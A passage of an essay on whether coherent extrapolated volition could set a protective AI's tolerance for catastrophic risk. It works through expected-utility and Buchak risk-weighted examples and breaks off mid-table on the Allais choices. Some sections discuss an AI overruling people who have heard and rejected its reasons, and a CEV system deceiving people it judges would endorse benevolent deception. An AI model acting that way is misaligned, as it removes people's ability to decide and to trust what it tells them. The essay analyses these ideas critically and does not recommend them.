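# Extrapolated human volition as a source of a protective AI's risk tolerance

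## What a protective AI would have to decide about risk

A protective AI is a hypothetical, highly capable AI whose task is to guard humanity against every kind of catastrophe, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other AI systems. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Such an AI could nearly always make the world slightly safer by forbidding more, but at some point most people would want it to stop adding restrictions. Its risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe it accepts in exchange for the benefits of a less restricted world.

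One proposal is that the AI should infer its risk tolerance from people, by working out how much risk they would accept if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want under those conditions. The best-known scheme of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI acts on the parts of humanity's extrapolated volitions that agree. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for superintelligent machines in general. It is an open question whether CEV can produce something as specific as a risk tolerance.

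### Why the tolerance cannot be zero

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011) gives the most concrete sketch of a protective AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. His system would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a very large number of robots. It must prevent people from developing technologies that threaten its ability to achieve its other goals, which include abolishing disease and scarcity. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel wants a time limit because he thinks a permanent or very long constraint on new technology would be undesirable, and he admits that the 200-year figure is arbitrary.

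The mandate doesn't specify how much risk the AI should tolerate. Almost any powerful technology threatens the system's other goals with some probability, so an AI that blocked every such threat would block most of science. Goertzel's own case for building the AI makes this problem worse, because he argues that advancing technology lets people do more and more damage with less money and education. An AI might greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe by closing some laboratories and controlling some weapons. To reduce it further, the AI would have to attend to smaller groups and more ordinary tools, and eventually to what individuals build at home and where they travel.

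Even then the risk would not reach zero, because restrictions carry dangers of their own. Forbidding biological research leaves the world with fewer vaccines, and depending on a machine for survival puts people in serious trouble if it breaks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes a failure scenario in which the AI stops working and people have to rebuild by their own labour a technology they no longer understand.

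Yudkowsky cited the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands* as an example of unlimited protection. Its robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress, without regard for liberty. He considered the future in that story lost, even though everyone in it is alive.

### Expected utility and the 1.5% limit

The standard way to compare a risky option with a safe one is by expected utility. Each possible outcome has a probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is, and a utility, which is a number for how good it is. To get an option's expected utility, one multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. According to expected utility theory, one should choose the option with the highest total.

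Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes a man choosing between a start-up and a dull but stable job. The stable job has utility 4. The start-up has a 1% chance of a wonderful outcome (utility 7), a 29% chance of a very good one (6), a 50% chance of one no better than the stable job (4) and a 20% chance of failure (1). The start-up's expected utility is therefore 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses it.

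A protective AI faces a choice of the same form. Suppose someone invents a hazardous technology. If the AI permits it, the result is either a flourishing world, worth 100, or catastrophe, worth 0. If the AI forbids it, the result is a safe but restricted world worth 98.5 for certain. Let p be the chance of catastrophe. Permitting then has an expected utility of 100 × (1 − p), and this is at least 98.5 as long as

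p ≤ 1 − 98.5/100 = 1.5%.

So an expected-utility maximiser permits the technology at a 1% risk and forbids it at 2%. If the ban does people much more harm, so that the restricted world is worth only 90, the limit rises to 10%.

For an expected-utility maximiser, valuing the restricted world at 98.5 means regarding it as exactly as good as a gamble with a 98.5% chance of the flourishing world and a 1.5% chance of catastrophe. Asking people for these values is therefore very close to asking them for their risk tolerance. The limit also depends on setting catastrophe at zero. If people regard a permanent collapse as worse than extinction and put it at −50, the gap between best and worst grows to 150, and the limit falls from 1.5% to 1.5/150, or 1%.

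### What moves the limit

Economists have studied more realistic versions of this choice, and their results show how much the limit can vary. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance per year of ending humanity, and that society chooses how long to run it. The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth, which Jones estimates at about six times a year's consumption for an average American today. The risk is worth taking until that ratio reaches ten, which is 10% divided by 1%.

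How soon society stops running the AI depends on what Jones calls risk aversion, which in his model is the curvature of utility, or how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. Above 1, utility has an upper limit. At a curvature of 2, society stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

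Growiec and Prettner consider a single gamble instead. They ask what probability of immediate extinction would leave a benevolent planner indifferent between having AI that automates all labour and doing without it. They assign extinction a value of zero, so, as in the 1.5% example, this probability is one minus the ratio of the world's value without the technology to its value with it. The figures below assume that growth accelerates to 30% a year and that the planner discounts future welfare at 3%.

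| Curvature of utility | Risk accepted in Jones's model | Risk accepted in Growiec and Prettner's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | – | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | – |

(Growiec and Prettner's running text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, which does not match their own table.)

At a curvature of 2, the two models' risk tolerances differ by a factor of more than three thousand. Much of that gap comes from how good each model assumes ordinary life already is. In Jones's model, an average American has six sevenths of the utility that unlimited consumption could provide. In Growiec and Prettner's, the world without the technology has 99.999% of the value of the flourishing one, so there is almost nothing to gain by taking the risk. Neither model establishes the right tolerance. Jones says he is not seeking an exact answer, and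 Growiec and Prettner warn that their curvature comes from studies of how people spread consumption over time, which may have little to do with how people feel about extinction.

The probabilities matter just as much. When Jones raises the annual risk from 1% to 2%, never starting is the best policy at every curvature in his table.

The last input is the attitude to risk, meaning how a person trades better possible outcomes against worse ones once the probabilities and values are settled. Expected utility theory allows no variation here, because it weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak argues that reasonable people can differ. Someone who gives more weight to the worse outcomes might value the start-up at 3.10 instead of 4.01 and take the stable job, without disagreeing about any probability or utility. The same weighting cuts the limit for the hazardous technology from 1.5% to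 about 0.75%. This weighting differs from curvature, although economists call both "risk aversion". Buchak's view is a minority one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory and risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it.

### Which inputs the AI could find out for itself

A risk tolerance therefore depends on the probabilities, the value of each outcome and the attitude to risk. A very capable AI is in a different position with respect to each of these.

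A protective AI could mostly estimate the probabilities itself. How likely a technology is to end in catastrophe is a factual question, and the AI should be able to answer it better than anyone else. It could presumably improve on Jones's figures of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up".

The value of each possible world depends partly on fact and partly on judgment. What the world would contain is a question of fact, and the answer can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. Jones finds that if AI also extends life expectancy, people might sensibly bear large existential risks even at high curvature, because longer lives offset lost lives directly in a way that extra consumption doesn't. But someone still has to judge how much those contents matter. Growiec and Prettner compare planners who maximise total welfare, maximise average welfare, or consider only the worst-off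 person. They conclude that whatever function an AI adopts, its parameters will differ from those of some of the people it serves. Risk tolerance also varies with people's circumstances. In Jones's model, the poor have more to gain from growth than the rich and would gamble more readily.

The attitude to risk looks most like something that belongs to people. If Buchak is right that reason permits more than one attitude, the AI could not deduce which one to adopt. It also could not simply infer the attitude from how people drive or what they smoke. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, since others live on after an individual dies.

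### Why someone would ask idealised people

The obvious alternatives are to ask people as they are now, or to let the builders pick a number.

Asking people now is unreliable because many of them are wrong about the facts. Yudkowsky tells a story about Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Now take a voter who values the restricted world at 98.5 and wants the technology banned because she believes that it carries a 5% risk, when the true figure is 0.5%. By her own values she should want it permitted, so, like Fred, she is asking for the wrong thing because of a factual mistake. Yudkowsky objects to direct votes because people's decisions fail to match what they would want if they understood better. He thought the mismatch might shrink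 as people grew wiser, until voting worked well enough.

The AI's builders might be well informed, but a risk tolerance they chose would still be their own. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. There is also some reason to expect the builders to accept too much risk. Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision to deploy transformative AI, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. An AI that enforced their choice would impose it on everyone, perhaps for centuries.

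Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, also warns against programming a superintelligence with the values of its time. Had the ancient Greeks done so, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and present-day values might look as bad to later generations. Arbital proposes agreeing on a method for finding the answer. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron, and who would both dislike a compromise figure, can still agree to let an AI settle the question by sound statistical reasoning. Similarly, a person who favours a risk limit of 0.1% and one who favours 5% might both accept whatever limit they would reach after learning and thinking more. Arbital concedes that such agreement is easier to get before anyone has seen the answer.

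Designs for protective AIs have moved toward using extrapolated volition. Goertzel's design tends to avoid anything that most people would firmly reject if they were told about it beforehand, which goes slightly beyond relying on what people actually say. LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI* goes further and lists humanity's extrapolated desires among the proposed design features.

The first of three ways the plan could fail is that people might go on disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable. Two physicists with enough evidence will converge on the electron's mass because it has only one, but there may be no such fact about acceptable risk. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean that an extrapolated volition is unpredictable or could come out several ways. According to Arbital, the AI should leave alone matters on which volitions don't cohere, such as pizza toppings. A protective AI can't easily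 do that with a hazardous technology, because permitting it exposes everyone to the risk and forbidding it restricts everyone.

The answer might also depend on what the AI tells people during the extrapolation, in what order, and which of their wishes about themselves it treats as improvements. Yudkowsky allowed that different satisfactory starting definitions might settle into different end points, each best by its own standard, and he accepted this as long as all of them were good places to live. That is harder to accept if one definition yields a risk limit of 1.5% and another yields 10%, because a technology with a 5% risk would be allowed under only one of them.

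The procedure might also need the risk tolerance it is supposed to produce. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," Yudkowsky wrote of the first version of the extrapolation, which the programmers have to write themselves. The problem is acute for a protective AI because hazardous technologies keep arriving while it works out how much risk people would accept, and it has to permit or forbid them on some basis. It also has to decide how much risk of having misread humanity it will accept before it acts on the result.

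## How coherent extrapolated volition is meant to work

Yudkowsky starts from the difference between what a person decides and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he mistakenly asks for box A. His decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B. If someone handed him box A, he would be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B. He would have asked for box B in the first place if he had known the diamond was there.

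These descriptions all point to the same box in Fred's case, but they can point to different choices when there is a risk of catastrophe. Someone who accepts a 0.5% risk for the sake of a better world, and is unlucky, will wish they had chosen differently. They may still have made the choice they wanted, given what anyone could have known.

Fred's problem is also easier than a protective AI's, because no uncertainty remains once he learns where the diamond is. A protective AI can know, at best, the probability that a hazardous technology will end in catastrophe. In a closer analogy, box A certainly holds a modest sum of money, and box B holds the diamond with 99% probability and a bomb otherwise. Even if Fred knows all of this, it isn't obvious which box he wants.

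### The clauses, and what each could do to a view of risk

Yudkowsky calls the procedure for working out a volition a "dynamic". The AI starts with a readout of a person's brain state, or an approximate model of their mind, and adds what it knows about the world. It then estimates what would happen if someone put new knowledge into that mind, had the person think for a year, and checked their opinions after fifty years of growing up. The result is a range of possible answers, each with a probability. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to build any of this.

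The definition of CEV is a list of clauses that specify the directions in which the AI should extrapolate. The voter from the earlier example values the restricted world at 98.5 out of 100, and so has a 1.5% risk limit, but mistakenly thinks that a technology with a 0.5% risk has a 5% risk.

The clause *knew more* covers Fred's mistake and the voter's. In Arbital's version, people would know everything the AI knew, so the extrapolated voter would assign the same probabilities as the AI. Learning more can change how much risk she would accept, too. If she learns that the ban would also stop work on several cures, she may value the restricted world at only 95, and so accept a risk of up to 5%.

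*Thought faster* also covers thinking smarter. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would realize after another week of thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. The voter might similarly find a third option, such as allowing the research only in two secure laboratories. She might also notice that the same decision will come up again. Ten technologies that each carry an independent 0.5% risk of catastrophe carry a combined risk of 4.9%. If 1.5% was the most total risk she would ever accept, she has to permit fewer technologies or raise her limit, and she may not be able to decide which even with more thought.

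*Were more the people we wished we were* deals with motives that people disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified at the plan if the hatred faded. So the murder isn't part of his volition. The AI might likewise find that the voter's caution is mostly a dread of anything new, which she dislikes in herself, and that her neighbour supports the technology because he likes to seem fearless, though he wishes he thought more about his children. The clause would then make her bolder and him more careful. Yudkowsky notes that the clause can also make a person harder to predict, since someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may have left many other decisions open.

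Arbital describes this direction as greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control, but says it is unclear which parts of the self should control the others. This makes risk tolerance difficult to extrapolate, because a person's fear and their ambition may each look like the part that needs controlling.

Yudkowsky includes the phrase *had grown up farther together* because he doesn't want the AI to model the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. The voter might spend years talking to people who are poor or ill and have more to gain from the technology than she does. People who share a risk might settle on a common limit, as they do with speed limits, though they can also talk one another into panic or complacency. Yudkowsky allows the AI to ignore some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, but it seems much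 harder to say which arguments about danger it should ignore. Arbital's short definition leaves out the clause about growing up together, even though it matters more for a shared risk than for most things people want.

Under the condition *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated*, people choose which of their own desires count. The AI checks whether a person wants a desire included before it works out what their desires imply. A mountaineer may enjoy danger and be glad of it, yet not want that taste to count when everyone's survival is at stake. Someone else may want the AI to disregard their fear of death. Both exclusions seem reasonable, but the first would lower the AI's risk tolerance and the second would raise it.

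Other clauses restrict the AI to acting where people's volitions converge and agree. The last clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, lets the procedure rewrite itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and expects better ones to replace them. One of them, spread, is high when the AI can't predict what someone would want, either because the answer is partly random or because it is too hard to compute. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The voter's extrapolation might end at a limit of 0.1% in six runs out of ten and 5% in the other four, depending on whether she first reads about a pandemic or a cure.

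Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Similarly, someone might resent the AI's ban on a risky activity as an attack on their freedom, but resent the danger if the AI didn't ban it.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition once you heard the explanation, as the voter would on learning that the risk is 0.5%. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. The voter might come to want a stricter limit after years of studying what humanity could achieve over the next million years. A long-distance volition is incomprehensible to your present self. The voter's very distant future self might accept a 20% risk of extinction for a benefit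 that the voter today has no concept of.

Yudkowsky recommends that people helping their friends extrapolate only a short distance. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky doesn't think the same precautions suit a powerful AI. He thinks a genie that warns Fred about a fatal wish and then grants it when Fred insists is hardly different from a murderer. A protective AI built on CEV would therefore sometimes overrule people who had heard its reasons and rejected them, so it would need to be right about the limit of their extrapolated risk tolerance.

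### The initial dynamic

The programmers have to write the first version of the extrapolation, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. It must work well enough to answer very complex questions, but it doesn't have to be the best version, because the AI can use it to find out which method of extrapolation people would prefer and then switch to that method. Yudkowsky also describes the task more generally, as writing code that humanity wants to run. That code might not extrapolate anything. People might want a legislature, a constitution, or for the AI to shut itself down.

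Yudkowsky admits that he originally conflated two purposes for CEV. As an initial dynamic, CEV is a first step meant to find out what people want to come next. As a "Nice Place to Live", it would be an ongoing government. He suggests features for that government, such as a small set of background rules that work like laws of nature and that everyone can learn. But he would keep them out of the initial dynamic, because they are guesses and such rules are easier to add later than to remove. Even if CEV served as a government, he would want it to last only long enough to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up".

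A numerical risk limit in the initial dynamic would be the same kind of guess. If the programmers wrote in 1.5% when people would on reflection have chosen 0.1%, the AI might permit a technology that killed everyone, leaving nobody to correct the number. If the limit were too strict, people would survive and could change it, although by then they might have grown used to living under it. Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore suggests that the lasting limit should come from the extrapolation, even if the AI needs a provisional one until then.

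The AI also couldn't avoid the problem by giving each person their own risk limit. Yudkowsky rejects starting with individual volition because people could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one but couldn't move back. A simpler objection in the case of extinction is that nobody can face the risk separately from everyone else.

### Indirect normativity, and which AI should use it

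CEV is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The EA Forum's entry on the term defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom presents it as a response to the problem that "we may not know what we truly want". If builders describe a way to find out what we want, they can leave most of the work to a system that reasons better than they do, and they allow for moral growth.

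A direct rule for a protective AI would be "never accept more than a 1.5% risk". Under CEV, which is an indirect rule, the AI would accept whatever risk people would accept under better conditions. Another indirect rule would have the AI work out what is morally right and do it. Such an AI might conclude that the right tolerance is 0.001% even if every idealised person would accept 1%. This works only if there is a moral fact about acceptable risk to discover. CEV can work without such a fact, but only if people agree.

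The two rules would be much closer under the theory of ethics described in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which holds that "right" refers to what our own decision-making would lead to if we extrapolated it in directions such as knowing more. People can favour CEV without accepting this theory. Yudkowsky himself writes that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

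The method is also very demanding. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) lists CEV as a candidate for a first-best solution but thinks it may be very difficult to implement, so he looks for easier ones. Arbital recommends CEV only to a project that is "extremely confident" it can align an AI with a complicated target. A CEV system would act on its own, with no fixed end to its task. Even "know more" is hard to define without relying on values, so the AI would first have to learn to understand what its builders mean, and CEV would rely on that ability.

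Arbital therefore suggests CEV for a project's second AI. The first should probably be a Task AGI, a general system that carries out limited tasks, used for some fairly simple act that removes the immediate danger. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

This order creates a problem for anyone who wants CEV to set an AI's risk tolerance, because the AI that gets humanity through the most dangerous period would be the one without CEV. Its risk tolerance would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from the people who operate it.

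### How alignment papers of 2026 regard CEV

Two 2026 papers accept part of CEV and reject the rest. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, agrees with CEV that the target should be idealised rather than read from people's behaviour. But it objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that the test of a right answer is still what humanity would want, and that nobody can apply this test without solving the whole extrapolation problem. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Above that floor, it accepts that values differ and doesn't guess at humanity's final ones.

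CEV and the floor differ most clearly on honesty. A CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that idealised versions of them would endorse some benevolent deception, which the floor would forbid. This could easily arise with a protective AI, which might conclude that people would be happier believing the world is safer than it is.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, treat CEV as an early form of indirect normativity. They want AI to support human flourishing, but they don't assume that ideas of flourishing extrapolate to a coherent endpoint. They propose many legitimate centres of oversight, and would let people and communities choose what their AI systems aim at. This suits education or medicine much better than dangerous pathogens, because if one community permits a pathogen and it escapes, people in communities that prohibited it could die too.

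*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) disputes that preferences are good enough evidence of what people value, and criticises AI researchers for borrowing from economics the assumption that behaviour reveals a person's values. This criticism applies only partly to CEV, which is supposed to include moral argument and the wish to be a better person. It applies more directly to anyone who infers a risk tolerance from people's existing choices.

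*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a problem that CEV cannot avoid as easily. People have preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, it is unclear which level should have authority, and dealing with an AI changes what people want. CEV gives considered preferences authority over immediate ones, but a protective AI also shapes the people whose considered preferences it is estimating. After thirty years of restrictions, they might value the restricted world at 99.9 instead of 98.5, and the AI would find that they wanted a stricter limit.

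### Agreeing on an aim and agreeing on a probability

Someone who doubts that human values have a coherent endpoint could still expect people to agree about catastrophe. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who comes from a remote people who have never heard of AI. Fred has no idea what an AI's code should look like, but he already wouldn't want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Yudkowsky guesses that "the more obvious the necessity", the more likely people's medium-distance volitions are to converge. He hopes that a rough extrapolation would be enough for "emergency first aid", a limited set of measures that most people would predictably support, leaving humanity to do the rest for itself.

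This is plausible for a nearly certain danger, but it doesn't follow that people would agree on how much risk to accept. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all rate the flourishing world 100 and extinction 0, agree on every probability and maximise expected utility. They differ only in how good they think the restricted world is.

| | Value of restricted world | Risk limit | 0.05% risk | 1% risk | 3% risk | 20% risk |
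|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99.9 | 0.1% | permit | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| Ben | 98.5 | 1.5% | permit | permit | forbid | forbid |
| Chloe | 90 | 10% | permit | permit | permit | forbid |

All three think extinction is by far the worst outcome. They agree about the technology with a 20% risk, where the necessity is obvious, and about the one with a 0.05% risk. They disagree about risks between 0.1% and 10%, and a single limit the AI might adopt on their behalf would naturally fall in that range.

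People with identical values could still disagree about which risks to allow. If Buchak is right that reasonable people can give extra weight to worse outcomes, someone with the same values as Ben might accept a risk of at most 0.75%, and would forbid the technology that Ben permits, which has a 1% risk.

An AI restricted to first aid still needs a numerical risk limit. If it acts only on dangers that all three want stopped, it applies Chloe's limit to everyone and will allow a technology with a 9% risk of extinction, even though Ana and Ben both reject that risk.

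A better forecast doesn't help either, because it may only show more precisely that people are divided. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition. An AI could be just as confident that between 48% and 52% would permit a technology with a 1% risk.

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect disagreements to shrink. Many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, on poor reasoning, or on impulses that people would rather not have or wouldn't want counted. He also argues that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, for example, so their wishes reinforce each other. These effects would probably narrow the range of risk limits people would want. Ana may be wrong about what life in the restricted world would be like, and Chloe may be showing off. But two people who love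 everyone can still disagree about whether to accept a 1% risk, because one wants to protect what humanity has and the other wants to give it the chance of something better.

The AI might need to know how to treat risk before it can extrapolate anyone's volition. *Superintelligence 14*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists questions that some people think must be settled before an AI is left to choose values. They include decision theory (how to choose under uncertainty) and how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. An AI with expected utility theory built in would probably conclude that the person with the 0.75% limit was reasoning badly and raise their limit to 1.5%. If Buchak is right, that person has made no mistake, and the AI would be replacing their attitude to risk with its own.

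## Whether a risk attitude is an error, a taste or a requirement of reason

There is a short argument that people would still disagree about acceptable risk however well an AI extrapolated their volitions. Extrapolation removes ignorance, bad reasoning and weak self-control, but some differences between people's risk attitudes come from none of these.

Extrapolation might do more than remove mistakes. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), people also grow up together, which could erase differences in their attitudes to risk even if nobody was wrong, much as people who move to a new town pick up its accent. Whether this would happen is a factual question, and experiments in which people reconsider their choices give some evidence about it.

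Philosophers mostly argue about whether people can differ in their risk attitudes without any of them being mistaken. If reason requires people to maximise expected utility, a good extrapolation would stop them giving bad outcomes extra weight. If Buchak is right, a risk attitude is closer to a taste. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, also leaves room for a less familiar view, that the one correct attitude is a cautious one. In that case, everyone's extrapolated volition might agree on a stricter limit on risk than an expected-utility maximiser would set.

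### Four things that look like risk aversion

Suppose Dora would forbid a technology with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Her caution has at least four possible explanations, and learning more would affect it differently under each.

Dora may find that extra benefits matter less and less to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. The first can't tolerate a second cup. The second would enjoy every cup as much as the last, but badly wants to be sure of getting one. If Dora is like the first, the restricted world already has most of what she wants, and new discoveries would add little. Full information might change this somewhat, for example if she hadn't realised that the discoveries would include a cure for her son's illness. But it wouldn't remove her caution altogether, because it isn't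 a mistake to care less about extra benefits.

Much everyday caution can't have this explanation. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if this person maximises expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, no matter how large the prize is, which hardly anyone would do.

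Dora may instead be like the other coffee drinker and give extra weight to the worse outcomes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes Nate and Kate, who are choosing where to have dinner. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting one at the other. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. Nate couldn't change Kate's mind by telling her a fact, because they already agree on all the facts. If Dora's caution is like Kate's, extrapolation would remove it only if it were irrational.

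Dora might instead dislike not knowing the probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of how many balls are black fits both preferences, because the first makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely.

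The same thing could happen with a hazardous technology. Suppose the AI's best estimate of the risk is 1%, but it can't rule out anything from 0.2% to 3%. If Dora values the restricted world at 98.5 out of 100, as Ben does, permitting the technology is worth 99 at the best estimate and 97 at the highest risk. Philosophers have proposed taking a weighted average of the two. Under that rule, Dora would permit the technology only if she gave the best estimate at least three quarters of the weight. This kind of caution disappears if the AI can find out the exact probability. If the AI has only a range, the extrapolated Dora would have only a range too, and philosophers disagree about whether there is any good reason for this caution.

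Finally, Dora may just be bad at probabilities. Someone who hears "1%" and pictures something more like 2% is making a mistake that full information and clearer thinking would remove. But Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to tell whether someone is weighting risks or reasoning badly about probability. A person who imagines 2% behaves almost exactly like one who understands 1% and gives the bad outcome double weight. If the AI raises the confused person's limit, it helps her, as someone helps Fred by giving him the right box, but it may be overruling the other person if it raises hers.

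### Buchak's theory

Economists had described people's behavior with rules that weight outcomes by rank, but Buchak argues that people who follow such a rule can be fully rational. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak represents a person's risk attitude with a risk function, r(p), which gives the weight they put on a benefit with probability p.

To apply it, one lists the possible outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst, which the person will get at least. One then adds each further improvement, multiplied by the weight for the chance of getting at least that much:

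REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, uₙ is the utility of the best, and p₂ is the chance of getting u₂ or better. A benefit that has no chance of occurring must get no weight, so r(0) = 0, and a certain benefit must get full weight, so r(1) = 1. A higher chance of a benefit must never get less weight than a lower chance of it.

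In the start-up example, the man is sure to get at least utility 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of getting 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. So the start-up is worth

1 + r(0.8) × 3 + r(0.3) × 2 + r(0.01) × 1.

If r(p) = p, this is the expected utility, 4.01. If r(p) = p², the weights fall to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and the start-up is worth 3.1001, which is less than the stable job's 4. If r(p) is the square root of p, unlikely benefits get more weight than their probability, and the start-up is worth 4.88.

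The hazardous technology is simpler because permitting it has only two outcomes, catastrophe at 0 and the flourishing world at 100. If p is now the chance of catastrophe, permitting is worth 100 × r(1 − p). Someone who values the restricted world at 98.5 permits the technology if that is at least 98.5. If r squares probabilities, this requires (1 − p)² ≥ 0.985, so p can be at most about 0.75%.

| Risk attitude | Risk function | Value of the start-up | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
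|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst case counts (maximin) | 0 unless p = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | p² | 3.10 | 0.75% |
| Neutral (expected utility) | p | 4.01 | 1.5% |
| Venturesome | √p | 4.88 | 2.98% |

Four people with these attitudes could agree about every fact and about the value of every outcome, and still want four different limits. Two of them would accept a technology with a 1% risk, and the other two would reject it.

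Maximin sets the limit at zero only if the restricted world is perfectly safe, which it wouldn't be. If forbidding the technology also leaves a tiny chance of catastrophe, both options have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to choose between them.

Buchak's main argument is that a person's values and probabilities don't determine how to combine them. Taking an average is one way, but she sees no special reason to prefer it. She suggests thinking of the risk function as a way of dividing benefits among a person's possible future selves. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten of every thousand possible selves suffer one, and the person has to decide how much the other 990 should give up for those ten. People who agree about what is at stake for each self might well answer differently, just as people disagree about how much a society should give up for its worst-off members.

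Buchak doesn't think that all risk attitudes are equally good. Someone who never leaves home because she might have a car accident can be perfectly consistent, but Buchak thinks we would rightly call her unreasonable, as we would someone who consistently preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. This would exclude some extreme answers. Someone with Ben's values who wanted a limit of 0.1% purely because of their risk attitude would need a risk function something like r(p) = p¹⁵. They would then value a 95% chance of a benefit at less than half of the benefit itself, which looks a lot like the caution of the person who never leaves home.

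A risk function doesn't have to be a simple power, however. Suppose someone is almost neutral about risk but counts every uncertain benefit at 2% less than its probability because it isn't guaranteed. If the restricted world were certain, this person would forbid a technology with even a one-in-a-billion risk, because permitting it could never be worth more than 98. If the restricted world also carried a small risk, both options would lose the 2% and the limit would return to about 1.5%. The answer depends heavily on how a person treats chances very close to certainty, and the AI could learn little about that from choices between jobs or restaurants.

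Giving more weight to bad outcomes also doesn't always make people more protective. Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that risk-sensitive theories sometimes favour bringing extinction forward, because a long future might be miserable. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* considers three possible outcomes: painless extinction, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable ones. Suppose these are worth 0, 100 and −100, and a continuing future has a 70% chance of being happy and a 30% chance of being miserable. Its expected utility is 40, but with r(p) = p² it is worth −2, slightly less than extinction. So the 0.75% limit holds only if catastrophe is the worst possible outcome.

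### The Allais choices

Many people's choices fit Buchak's theory better than expected utility theory. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who described two choices in 1953. The first is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million. Most people take the certain million in the first and the chance of five million in the second.

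Each option can be written as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
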